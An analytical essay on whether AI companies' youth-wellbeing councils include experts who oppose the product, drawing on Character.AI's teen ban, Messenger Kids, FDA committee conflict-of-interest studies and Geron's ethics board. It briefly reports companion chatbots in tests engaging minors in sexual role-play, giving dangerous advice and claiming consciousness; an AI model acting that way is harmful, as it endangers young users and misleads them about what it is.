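A clinician who holds that no minor should have a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend or partner) seems to be a clear case of an expert who objects to the product itself. The Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention charity, takes this position in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, writing that "no emotionally responsive chatbot should be offered to anyone under 18". It argues that companions delay users from seeking help, undermine real relationships and create false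 intimacy. Better filters wouldn't remove these harms, because they come from the companion working as its makers intend.

Whether an expert objects to the product or only to a feature depends on what counts as the product. For an app that consists of companion characters, the clinician's view rules out the whole service for minors. For a general chatbot, the same clinician might only want the company to stop it from acting like a friend. ChatGPT for Teens is a borderline case. OpenAI's rules forbid it to encourage emotional dependence, but Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. It therefore makes little sense to sort experts into opponents and supporters of AI, because their views depend on the particular product and group of users.

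### Companion chatbots and Character.AI's ban

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, reached the clinician's conclusion in April 2025. Its staff worked with experts from Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions for *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). The testers easily got round the age limits and drew the chatbots into sexual role-play. The chatbots also gave dangerous advice and claimed to be conscious, despite disclaimers. Common Sense Media rated them "Unacceptable" for minors and recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

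Some of these faults, such as the weak age checks, can be fixed, but fixing others would mean making a different product. James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, said that the companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". Nina Vasan, who founded Brainstorm and presented the same assessment, left more room for a redesign, saying that companies "can build better" and that children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards". In its review of Character.AI, Common Sense Media mentioned at least two studies suggesting that companions might ease loneliness, but cautioned against treating this as established.

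Six months later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit until chat ended by 25 November. Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company also promised a new system for checking ages. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change would affect about 10% of 20 million users.

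Teenagers kept access to the app but lost open-ended chat, the companion product that Common Sense Media had rejected. In explaining the change, Character.AI referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. Those questions concern the product itself, because better safeguards wouldn't resolve them.

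The opponents' position prevailed, but probably not because experts persuaded the company in a meeting. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. The FTC had ordered it to hand over information the month before, and families were suing it, in at least one case over a teenager's suicide. The experts may have helped indirectly, if journalists, lawyers or officials used their findings. But the assessment had been public since April, and the company acted only after legal and political pressure had grown.

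Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban overall but warned that teenagers who abruptly lost a companion because of it might harm themselves. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern compared the loss to the death of a best friend or boyfriend and said that "at least some suicidal behavior" had been associated with such losses. An association in a few cases doesn't establish how large the risk is, but Halpern thought it serious enough to ask California's public health department to warn parents.

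Character.AI replied that it was phasing the ban in slowly, had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and given users lists of mental-health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted the company to wean users off more gradually and actively help them reach clinicians. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company hadn't addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off dependent users.

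Halpern's warning is a reason to consider whether to withdraw a companion product separately from whether to launch one, because withdrawal takes something away from people already attached to it. The warning doesn't support offering companions to new users. It also gives companies a reason to hear objections before launch, when no users would lose anything if the product were cancelled.

### Messenger Kids

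Facebook had that chance in 2017. That December it launched Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13 that carried no advertising and let parents approve each contact. Facebook said it had developed the app with thousands of parents and a dozen expert advisers. Throughout the launch, it cited the advisers, academics and families who it said had helped shape the app over the previous year.

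At the end of January 2018, a group of outside experts asked Facebook to withdraw Messenger Kids rather than improve its parental controls. IAPP's *Child advocates urge Facebook to discontinue Messenger Kids* reports that the signatories included more than 100 children's advocates, civil society groups and medical researchers. They thought it irresponsible to extend social media to young children and cited research linking social media use to depression in teenagers. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, answered that the company had created the app with "an advisory committee of parenting and developmental experts", with families and with the National PTA, the US association of parents and teachers.

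This reply cited advice on how to build the app, but the critics' objection was that Facebook shouldn't have built it. An advisory committee can answer that objection only if the company asked it whether to go ahead and some of its members might have said no.

Two weeks later the magazine Wired looked into the committee and found that at least seven of its 13 members had some financial tie to Facebook, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Messenger Kids Advocates Were Facebook-Funded* (2018). They included the National PTA, Blue Star Families, the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence and ConnectSafely, whose head publicly backed Meta's AI alerts to parents in 2026.

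Facebook confirmed that more than half of the board had financial ties to the company, according to *Facebook forges ahead with kids app despite expert criticism* (Ortutay, 2018). It said it hadn't hidden the donations, though it hadn't publicised them either. The money typically paid for logistics or activities such as anti-bullying programmes and parent roundtables. Many of the advisers received nothing. Another adviser, the Family Online Safety Institute, had a Facebook executive on its board, alongside executives from Disney, Comcast and Google.

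Facebook invited Common Sense Media, a prominent critic, only when the process was nearly over, and wouldn't comment publicly on why. James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, said Facebook knew "we opposed their position". His group thought the company should never have released a product aimed at children.

Lewis Bernstein, one of the advisers, said that Wired had unfairly faulted him and his colleagues for accepting travel expenses to Facebook seminars. Bernstein had worked for three decades at Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*. He had since become a paid Facebook consultant but said that he wasn't one while advising on the app. He also argued that Common Sense Media had its own interests, because companies including Comcast had donated $50 million of airtime for its campaign on technology addiction. Common Sense Media disputed this, saying that the $50 million was the value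 of airtime commitments that it had also used for other campaigns.

The late invitation to Common Sense Media may have mattered more than Facebook's funding of advisers, which was the subject of most of the argument. If Facebook had replaced the seven funded members with unfunded ones who thought a messaging app for six-year-olds was a reasonable idea, it would have answered Wired's criticism but still heard no objection to the product during most of the year of development.

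Facebook kept the app. It had released a version for Amazon devices in January, and released one for Android the same week as Wired's report.

### The case for leaving opponents out

A company could defend a panel without opponents. OpenAI and Meta didn't do so when they announced their councils, but the best argument available to them runs roughly as follows:

1. The product will exist whatever the council thinks, and the council's purpose is to improve it.
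2. An expert whose answer is always "no" adds little to the design.
3. Members see confidential work, so the company must be able to trust them.
4. The company should therefore choose members who accept that the product will go ahead.

People at OpenAI speak as though teenagers' use of AI were a given. Sara Johansen, a founding member of the council who now heads OpenAI's product policy on mental health, said that "technology is part of teens' lives" and that the company's responsibility is to "meet that reality". The obvious objection is that a company decides what to offer minors, as Character.AI showed when it reversed course.

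The company can reply that teenagers would go elsewhere or lie about their age. This reply is strong for ChatGPT, which about a quarter of US teenagers were already using for schoolwork at the start of 2025. If they will use it anyway, a version with protections may well be better for them than the adult one. The reply is weaker for a product that has no users yet, as with Messenger Kids during its development. Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't justify keeping opponents off the council. The company could make the argument to them there, and they might have evidence about how many teenagers would really switch.

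The claim that a fixed "no" adds little is partly right, because a company can't learn whether its design is good or bad from the verdict of an expert who rejects every design. The expert's reasons may still be useful. The Jed Foundation, which rejects AI companions for minors, also offers detailed suggestions for other chatbots, including one-tap cards for reaching a counsellor, tighter limits late at night and supportive messages 24 to 72 hours after a crisis.

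Other opponents of AI companions have worked directly with companies. Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on its parental controls, according to Consumer Reports. Vasan helped Pinterest design a "compassionate search" and advised TikTok on managing screen time, according to IFEBP's biography, *Nina Vasan, M.D., M.B.A*.

A company could fairly answer that none of these people was improving a product they wanted abolished. Common Sense Media rejected companions for minors but not ChatGPT, and Vasan's objection wasn't to Pinterest. Someone who thinks a companion app for teenagers is wrong in itself may refuse to help improve it, or may help only half-heartedly. But that person can still help with related decisions. Halpern and Torney both supported keeping minors away from companions and had practical advice on how to end access safely.

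A company that worries about trusting an opponent with its plans can use a confidentiality agreement, as it can with any other adviser. Common Sense Media's dealings with OpenAI suggest that an organisation can be both an adviser and a critic. After OpenAI released the parental controls, Common Sense Media credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" but rated it "High Risk" for teenagers and advised them not to use it for emotional support.

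Some executives would take that rating as a reason never to consult a critic again. The companies' best argument is probably that an agreement prevents leaks but doesn't make engineers speak freely in front of someone who wants their project cancelled. That supports meeting opponents separately, early enough to affect the decision, but not excluding them altogether.

Even if all the premises hold, they justify only a panel that helps with design. They don't entitle the company to cite the panel when someone asks whether the product should exist, as Davis did. A company that relies on this argument ought to tell the public that it asked its experts how to build the product, not whether to build it.

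### The case for including them

Critics argue that the main safety question is whether to offer a product to a vulnerable group at all, because not offering it prevents every harm it would cause them. The companies assume it will be offered. If nobody on a panel would say no, the experts appear to agree that the product should be offered. The critics conclude that a company that publicises its panel should include people on it who object to the product.

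Whether to launch may not be the main question for a chatbot that millions of teenagers already use. Most of the harm that a council can prevent may then depend on details, such as how quickly a parent hears that a child is in danger. A decision not to offer a product also prevents its benefits. The critics can reply that companies keep making new decisions about which products to offer and to whom. OpenAI made one when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, and Axios, in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), expected the launch to rekindle debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. The critics' premise therefore seems true of new products and age groups, but less often of small changes to an existing service.

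Readers can make allowances for a council's advice only if they know what the company asked, even when the council is openly advisory. When an announcement credits "guidance from experts", a parent can't tell whether the experts endorsed giving teenagers a chatbot or just improved the wording of a warning.

A more serious difficulty is that a small panel can't include every view, so the absence of one that few experts hold means little. The critics therefore need to show that the objection is common among experts. The signatures against Messenger Kids and the positions of Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation show that serious people hold it, but not what share of the profession does, because an open letter collects names only from those who agree.

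Opponents also have reason to be wary of joining a council. A company could listen to them, launch the product anyway and then advertise that it had consulted its critics. One opponent among eight members might make the council look more credible without changing any decision. Publishing the opponent's dissent would largely remove this danger. Reserving seats for opponents might help too, although someone would have to decide which views deserve one.

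The companies' argument is stronger for a panel that works only on design, but the critics are right about any panel that a company cites to reassure the public about a launch.

### Uninvited or unwilling

A panel may lack opponents of the product because the company didn't invite them or because they refused, and readers can't tell which from the list of members. The company is responsible for its invitations, but it can't make anyone accept.

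The best evidence of why a council has few objectors would be the list of people the company approached. If a third of the experts in a field object to a product, a representative list of 30 would include about ten objectors. If the company approached only two objectors and both accepted, its invitations explain the shortage. If it approached ten and one accepted, refusals explain it. The company could publish these numbers without naming anyone who declined.

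The timing and terms of an invitation also matter. An opponent who hears about a product a week before launch can do little except lend it their reputation. A contract that forbids members to criticise the company in public would drive away many critics, and the company might then truthfully report that they had declined. Asking those who refused whether they would have accepted on other terms would show how much the terms contributed to their refusal.

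In the Messenger Kids case, the timing counts against Facebook. It eventually invited Common Sense Media, so it can't have thought the organisation unsuitable or certain to refuse. Steyer's account of Facebook's motive is a guess by an interested party, but Facebook declined to give another explanation.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Common Sense Media advised it on parental controls, so at least one prominent critic was willing to help. By November 2025 a coalition of suicide-prevention clinicians and researchers, and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, had also written to OpenAI and other chatbot makers, Whiteside told Frances. The coalition commended OpenAI's recent steps as a start but called them "not nearly enough", and urged developers to draw on decades of research into preventing suicide.

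Whiteside's team had earlier worked with Facebook and Instagram on resources for users who posted about suicide, a collaboration Whiteside considered a success. Specialists of this kind therefore seem willing to work with technology companies. But someone who writes a letter or helps with one project might still turn down a seat on a standing council, and OpenAI hasn't said whom it invited.

### OpenAI's founding members

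The council that OpenAI announced in October 2025 had no suicide-prevention specialist. According to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), the news site Ars Technica found this striking because criticism of ChatGPT had centred on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Meta's council, formed in 2026, does include someone affiliated with the National Council for Suicide Prevention.

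Adding an expert from a missing field doesn't necessarily add an objection to the product itself. Whiteside wants chatbots to guide suicidal people towards human help, which assumes that they will be talking to chatbots. A specialist who shared this view would probably have raised demanding objections to OpenAI's features but none to the product. The clinicians in OpenAI's physician network do advise it on crises, but they may have little say in which products it offers.

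The biographies on OpenAI's page describe what the founding members study, but not whether any of them thought that teenagers shouldn't use ChatGPT. Some of their subjects are more closely tied to the benefits of technology than others. David Mohr and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary work on digital tools for mental health, while David Bickham could find good or bad effects in his research on social media, and Mathilde Cerioli's nonprofit deals with both the risks and the opportunities of AI for children.

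Andrew Przybylski directs research on young people and digital technology at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* describes "some researchers" as convinced that smartphones caused the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. This wording suggests that the question is still open. The same page lists a seat on a Google panel on youth and technology.

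Johansen's background is the most surprising. According to Stanford HAI's undated profile *Sara Johansen*, Johansen was director of clinical innovation at Brainstorm before joining OpenAI's staff. Brainstorm is the laboratory that helped Common Sense Media conclude that minors shouldn't use AI companions. Johansen may not have worked on that assessment or agreed with it, and ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion. Still, OpenAI evidently didn't avoid everyone connected with a well-known objection to a related product.

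Members of a panel like this could disagree about technology and still agree about ChatGPT. A researcher who has spent years documenting the harms of social media may think that chatbots need strict limits but that teenagers should still be able to use them. To tell whether anyone on the council objects to the product itself, a reader would need to know whether each member thinks 13-year-olds should have ChatGPT.

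### What outside experts said of ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quoted three child-safety experts from outside the company. All three said the product needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it to families, and that OpenAI should reveal more about how its protections worked. None was quoted as saying that teenagers shouldn't have ChatGPT no matter how OpenAI designed it.

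Torney thought that OpenAI had made important commitments and wanted evidence that they worked. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, after staff review, when a teenager's conversation suggests danger. Common Sense Media tested an earlier version of the alerts in November 2025 with messages that explicitly mentioned suicide. The alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 to arrive, and some never came. Torney acknowledged that OpenAI might have improved them since. He also doubted that OpenAI's age-estimation system identified close to all the teenagers using ChatGPT, and the company hadn't published the error rates.

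Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, was harsher, saying that nothing held OpenAI accountable and that its existing restrictions on subjects such as suicide and drugs either failed or wore off. He wanted the company to test the alerts on a smaller group to find out both whether they flagged the right conversations and whether they left teenagers better off. His position is close to that of the researcher who thinks the evidence is too weak, and the trial he proposed would give the company a way to answer that objection.

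Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, favoured the new alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on their families. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. All three experts considered it a weakness that the alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. Golin said most parents don't do this.

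So (2026) reports in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* that Jain called for independent testing and that Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay complained that the teen version left long-term memory on unless a parent restricted it. Torney and Radesky wrote that separate, age-appropriate versions for minors were the right direction "philosophically", but noted that Common Sense Media had rated the earlier ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental-health support.

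This is a small sample, and journalists choose whom to quote much as companies choose whom to invite. A reporter who wants comments on the details of a launch may pass over people who reject the whole idea. But Common Sense Media had shown in 2025 that it was willing to call for keeping minors off a product entirely, and it didn't do so here. Experts seem to object to the product itself much more often when it is a companion than when it is a general chatbot. If so, OpenAI could have appointed several of its best-known critics without appointing anyone who wanted teenagers off ChatGPT.

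## Independence from the company

A psychologist who thinks ChatGPT suits teenagers may have no connection with OpenAI, and one who has doubts may depend on OpenAI for a grant. Readers of a council's membership list therefore need to know about the members' ties as well as their opinions. Independence means freedom from ties of money, position or prior commitment that give a member reason to favour the company. There are three kinds:

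- financial independence, which members lack if the company pays them fees, funds their research or has given them shares
- institutional independence, which members lack if the company funds their employer or charity
- intellectual independence, which members lack if they have built a career on the premise that products of this kind help people

An adviser can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. Facebook had funded several of the organisations that advised it on Messenger Kids. An employee who represented one of them but had never personally received money from Facebook would have been financially but not institutionally independent. A professor who takes a consulting fee from a company that gives the university nothing is institutionally but not financially independent. Someone who has spent twenty years designing mental-health apps on public grants has no financial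 or institutional tie to the company, but would have to question much of their own work to conclude that such apps don't help. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats this kind of "intellectual bias" as a separate concern from financial conflicts.

An expert who has campaigned against chatbots for years also has a strong prior commitment. But that commitment gives them no reason to favour the company, so it affects the panel's balance rather than the expert's independence.

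Leaving advisers unpaid removes only the financial tie that a fee for serving on the council would create. Snap's unpaid advisers could still work for charities that Snap funds, and the young adults it chose because they were committed users probably already think well of the product.

### How drug advisers with ties vote

The best evidence on whether ties affect advice comes from the FDA's drug committees. Their members declare ties to the drug's maker and its competitors, then vote in public, so researchers can compare the ties with the votes.

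In 2005 a panel considered whether the painkillers Bextra, Vioxx and Celebrex belonged on the market. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the ten advisers with company ties voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return. The other members voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx, so the ten advisers' votes reversed both results. Their votes didn't change the result for Celebrex, which only one member of the whole panel wanted to withdraw. But this was a single notorious meeting, which isn't enough to establish what usually happens.

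Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial tie. Seventy-six meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. The researchers took one vote from each and compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, so that differences between good and bad drugs wouldn't distort the result. Only 23 of the 76 meetings could be used for this comparison, because the others had unanimous votes or no members with ties.

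Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without ties. If half of the members without ties supported a drug, about 55% of those with ties would. The ratio was 1.20 for ties to a competitor. It was 0.74 for ties to the sponsor, but that figure comes from only 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance. Removing every member with a tie wouldn't have changed the outcome at any meeting.

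The paper argues that nobody would tolerate this much bias in a jury. But it wrongly describes the 1.10 as a 10% increase, for each member with a tie, in the likelihood that the meeting favours the drug. The figure describes only how members cast their own votes. Lurie called the relationship "small" in testimony to the FDA from CSPI (2024), a consumer group.

It is odd that advisers with ties to one drug company favour a competitor's drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with strong ties to sponsors, or that a tie to any drug company may reflect a favourable attitude to the industry. If the second explanation is right, the money is partly a sign of what an adviser already thought, and returning it wouldn't change the adviser's vote.

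### Ties to one company and to several

Pham-Kanter (2014) had far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. After adjusting for other factors, Pham-Kanter estimated that the odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members whose only tie was to the sponsor as for members without ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high as for members without ties, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

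The largest figure was for members who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, whose odds of voting for it were 4.97 times as high. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts these results into probabilities. Committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those on its advisory board alone.

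Pham-Kanter offered Relias Media two explanations for why members with several ties voted like members with none. Those with several ties may depend less on any one company, or they may have more expertise or scepticism than other members. Pham-Kanter also warned that a biased doctor might seek out extra ties to look like one of these experts.

But the study doesn't establish that several ties are safer than one. The p-value for members with several ties, 0.48, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the 1.49 for exclusive ties. The advisory-board result is stronger but imprecise, with an implied interval of about 1.6 to 15.

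We can't tell from the study why advisory-board members voted so favourably. A company presumably invites people who think well of its work, then pays them and explains its plans to them, and any of these could account for the votes. The advisory-board finding is the most relevant result in the drug research for interpreting an AI company's expert council, because every member of such a council sits on the company's advisory board.

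### Later studies and later payments

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence that members' ties affected their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. Sponsors have some influence over who these speakers are, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions when a sponsor had flown one in. Ties therefore seem to be most strongly associated with support among people the company helped to choose.

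Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative one when they used a broader definition. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better. They also report that average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts. Other things, such as the quality of the drugs, may have changed at the same time, but the result is a reason not to assume that a panel without ties will be stricter.

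Institutional ties have received less attention. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the members who represent patients and consumers on drug committees. They seldom have direct financial ties to industry. But at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of them had a paid or unpaid role in an advocacy organisation that drug companies funded, and at 11% of meetings the organisation had received money from the sponsor. The study didn't test whether these ties affected anyone's vote.

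An adviser's financial tie to a company can also begin after the adviser votes. Science (2018) traced payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had voted to approve, or from competitors. Seven received more than $1 million. Carl Elliott, a medical ethicist at the University of Minnesota, called such benefits a way of "postponing your reward".

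AstraZeneca, which made one of the drugs, said it knew of no effort to support former advisers beyond ordinary work it might have sought from them as experts. That is plausible, since the FDA and drug companies both want leading specialists. Comparing these payments with payments to members who voted no, or to similar specialists who never sat on a panel, would help show whether companies were rewarding votes.

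### What carries over to AI councils

The FDA appoints the members of its committees, checks their finances and holds the meetings in public, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains. Members often vote on a stated question, such as whether the agency should approve a drug. OpenAI and Meta appoint their own advisers and have published no votes, so nobody can repeat Lurie's comparison for their councils.

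The sizes of these effects don't carry over to company councils, so the 84% figure doesn't predict how many members of OpenAI's council will back a given feature. On average, only 13% of a drug committee's members had a financial interest in a company whose product was under review, and the FDA may have screened out some of the strongest conflicts. A company's council has no such majority of outsiders. Its members also advise the company, whereas the advisory-board members in Pham-Kanter's data advised a regulator.

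Pham-Kanter thought institutions should worry more about ownership and advisory-board seats than about other ties. It seems reasonable to assume that for expert councils, too, the type of tie matters more than the number of ties. A council member who later appears before a legislature or regulator to discuss the company's product should therefore disclose the seat, even if it was unpaid.

Members chosen by a regulator can still have financial conflicts. Between 2018 and 2025, members stepped aside or the FDA excluded them in 15 of 496 invitations to meetings of the committees that review opioids. GAO criticised the agency for not publishing how it identifies financial conflicts. A KFF Health News report carried by Fortune (2024) found records of payments from the device maker Abbott associated with 10 of the 14 voting members of one FDA panel.

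### Geron and the paid ethicists

Biotechnology companies also had ethics boards in the late 1990s. These resemble AI councils more closely than drug companies' boards do, because the company chose the members and received the advice. Geron, a Californian company, was paying for research at three US universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, from which all the body's tissues develop. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*, its executives expected a public debate, and senior managers suggested an outside board to evaluate the ethics of the research. Geron formed the board in 1998.

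In March 1999 five of the board's members published *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999). All five agreed that scientists could conduct the research ethically, provided they met certain conditions. The public was deeply divided, partly because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos.

Five ethicists chosen at random would all have said yes 3% of the time if ethicists had been evenly split on the question, and 33% of the time if four in five accepted the research. Selection could also have produced the agreement without any influence from money, since someone who thought destroying an embryo was always wrong might well have refused to join.

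Elliott became a persistent critic of such arrangements, in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), and elsewhere. Writing in the London Review of Books, Elliott listed Geron, Pfizer and Eli Lilly among the corporations reported to have employed bioethicists as consultants. A later article in the Lancet argued that professional journals should not publish bioethics papers funded by industry, and gave Geron's funding of articles on stem-cell research as an example, according to BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?*

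Elliott argues in First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy* that the main danger is that companies use bioethicists, whether or not the bioethicists know it. Ethics boards "look like watchdogs" but "they are used like show dogs". This is Elliott's most damaging criticism, and it applies even if money changes no one's mind. A company could use a panel of completely independent people this way by displaying their names and ignoring their advice.

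People who had served on these boards disagreed about the criticism. Ronald Green, who chaired the ethics board of another biotechnology company, Advanced Cell Technology, accepted that industry funding might make the field less critical but thought the risk manageable. Arthur Caplan, who resigned from the same board, complained that the company was using his name without seeking his advice. Christianity Today's *Wanna Buy a Bioethicist?* (2001) reports that the company was paying him well. Glenn McGee, who also resigned, called corporate ethics boards "rubber stamps". Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, a response to Elliott's Lancet article, rejects the charge in its title.

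Caplan's resignation shows that a paid adviser can still break with a company. It also supports Elliott's point, because the payment apparently hadn't stopped Caplan from giving honest advice, but the company hadn't asked for it. Green's defence is about how funding affects ethicists' judgement, so it doesn't address a company's failure to ask for advice.

### The ties of OpenAI's founding members

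OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it pays its council, so outsiders can't judge the members' financial independence. Some facts about their other ties are public. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) reports that council member Robert Ross previously advised OpenAI's nonprofit commission. A reader might reasonably ask whether he was paid for that work. The earlier position doesn't show what advice he gave there or on the council.

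OpenAI's page mentions no dealings with Tracy Dennis-Tiwary's company, Arcade Therapeutics, so the disclosed facts raise a question about intellectual independence but not about money from OpenAI. The company alone would probably have been a misleading guide to Dennis-Tiwary's view of chatbots. Someone who creates games for mental health presumably believes that technology can help, but Dennis-Tiwary wrote in 2024 that using unreliable "social AI" with children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern".

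David Mohr's work on treatment technology would be an equally poor guide. Mohr argued in 2017 that apps could help people who can't get to a therapist, but in 2024 told the Wall Street Journal that AI was not yet close to acting as a therapist. Munmun De Choudhury was more hopeful in April 2025, telling the New York Times that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine could be better than none. But a 2023 study by De Choudhury had reported that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

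Andrew Przybylski co-authored a 2023 study disputing the idea that internet access has broadly harmed mental health. That finding suits technology companies, but it isn't a tie to them, and treating it as one would penalise researchers for their results. It does make Przybylski's initial position easier for a company to predict, which matters for selection even if the research is sound.

To judge institutional independence, readers would need to know who funds the members' employers. OpenAI doesn't say on its page, for instance, whether it donates to everyone.AI, Mathilde Cerioli's nonprofit. Sara Johansen went from the council to a job at OpenAI, which resembles the later payments to drug advisers. The move doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected any earlier advice, and OpenAI may have wanted the same expertise both times. A cooling-off period between the two roles would have removed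 that doubt.

### How many experts have no ties

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test, in a neighbouring field, of an argument a company could make that it can't avoid ties because the leading experts all have them. The study covered 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A search of public records found recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through funding, joint research or employment, for 49% of the papers but only 21% of their 1,210 authors.

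Much of that gap could arise because a paper is counted if even one of its authors has a tie. A random team of three would include at least one such author about half the time. But the ties were also concentrated, with the top 10% of authors having 79% of the total years of industry funding and collaboration, counting each company separately. Authors with three or more of these papers were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

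About 950 of the authors had no tie that the researchers could find. The real number is probably lower, because when the researchers also examined the CVs of a group of journal editors, public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding they identified. Many of the authors also wouldn't be suitable for a council on teenagers' wellbeing. Even so, a company should be able to find competent people without ties to it, though it would have much more trouble finding famous ones. Companies that want well-known names to reassure the public will therefore tend to appoint people who already have ties to the industry, though not necessarily to the company itself.

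Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether prominent researchers attract companies or whether company data and money help make researchers prominent. They found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on how platforms work, and about average in papers on mental health.

Regulators' experience also suggests that conveners can find experts without ties if they look for them. In 2007, 94% of US physicians had a financial relationship with industry. But according to Medical Economics' *USC study*, only 6.2% of the members of one federal vaccine committee and 1.9% of another reported a financial conflict between 2016 and 2024. Few experts have a relationship with the particular company whose product is under discussion. Cooper and Golec's results suggest that excluding those few can still reduce a panel's expertise.

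### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is the usual remedy when a panel can't or won't exclude people with ties, but it often fails because people don't disclose them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 42% of the social-media papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests.

Disclosure rules can get advisers to reveal more about their ties without reducing the ties. In 2002 the FDA began requiring advisory committee members to give more detail about their interests. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance with most of the new requirements soon approached 100%, but the share of members with ties barely changed. The rules didn't require members to name competitors, and the share of competitor ties in which the competitor was named fell from 54% to 1%.

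People may also disclose a tie while sincerely believing it doesn't affect them. The Incidental Economist describes a study of doctors who attended all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said the invitations wouldn't influence them, but their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled. Elliott similarly argued that declaring a payment does little to remove the bias it causes in bioethicists.

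In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest could make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, others if it was high. The second group gave higher figures, and even higher ones when they knew participants would be told about their incentive. Participants who were told discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

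The advisers may have felt that a warning made it acceptable to exaggerate, or they may have expected the participants to discount their figures and raised them to compensate. Neither motive fits a council well, because a psychologist has a professional reputation to protect and usually advises the company in private, where staff already know about any fee. The finding more relevant to councils is that people who learn of an adviser's bias may not allow for it enough. Readers of American newspapers were better at allowing for bias in political endorsements, but they had often had years to learn their paper's politics. Parents who read about a council once, when a feature launches, are more like the people guessing at the jar, and telling them about the members' fees might not make them sceptical enough.

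## Balanced membership and who decides what counts as balance

A panel is balanced when it includes the main opposing views in its field, whatever ties its members have. If a company appoints eight psychologists who have never taken money from a technology firm, and all eight think teenagers should have chatbots, the panel is independent but not balanced. If the company instead appointed four of its own paid consultants and four consultants to the lawyers suing it, the panel might well be balanced, but none of its members would be independent.

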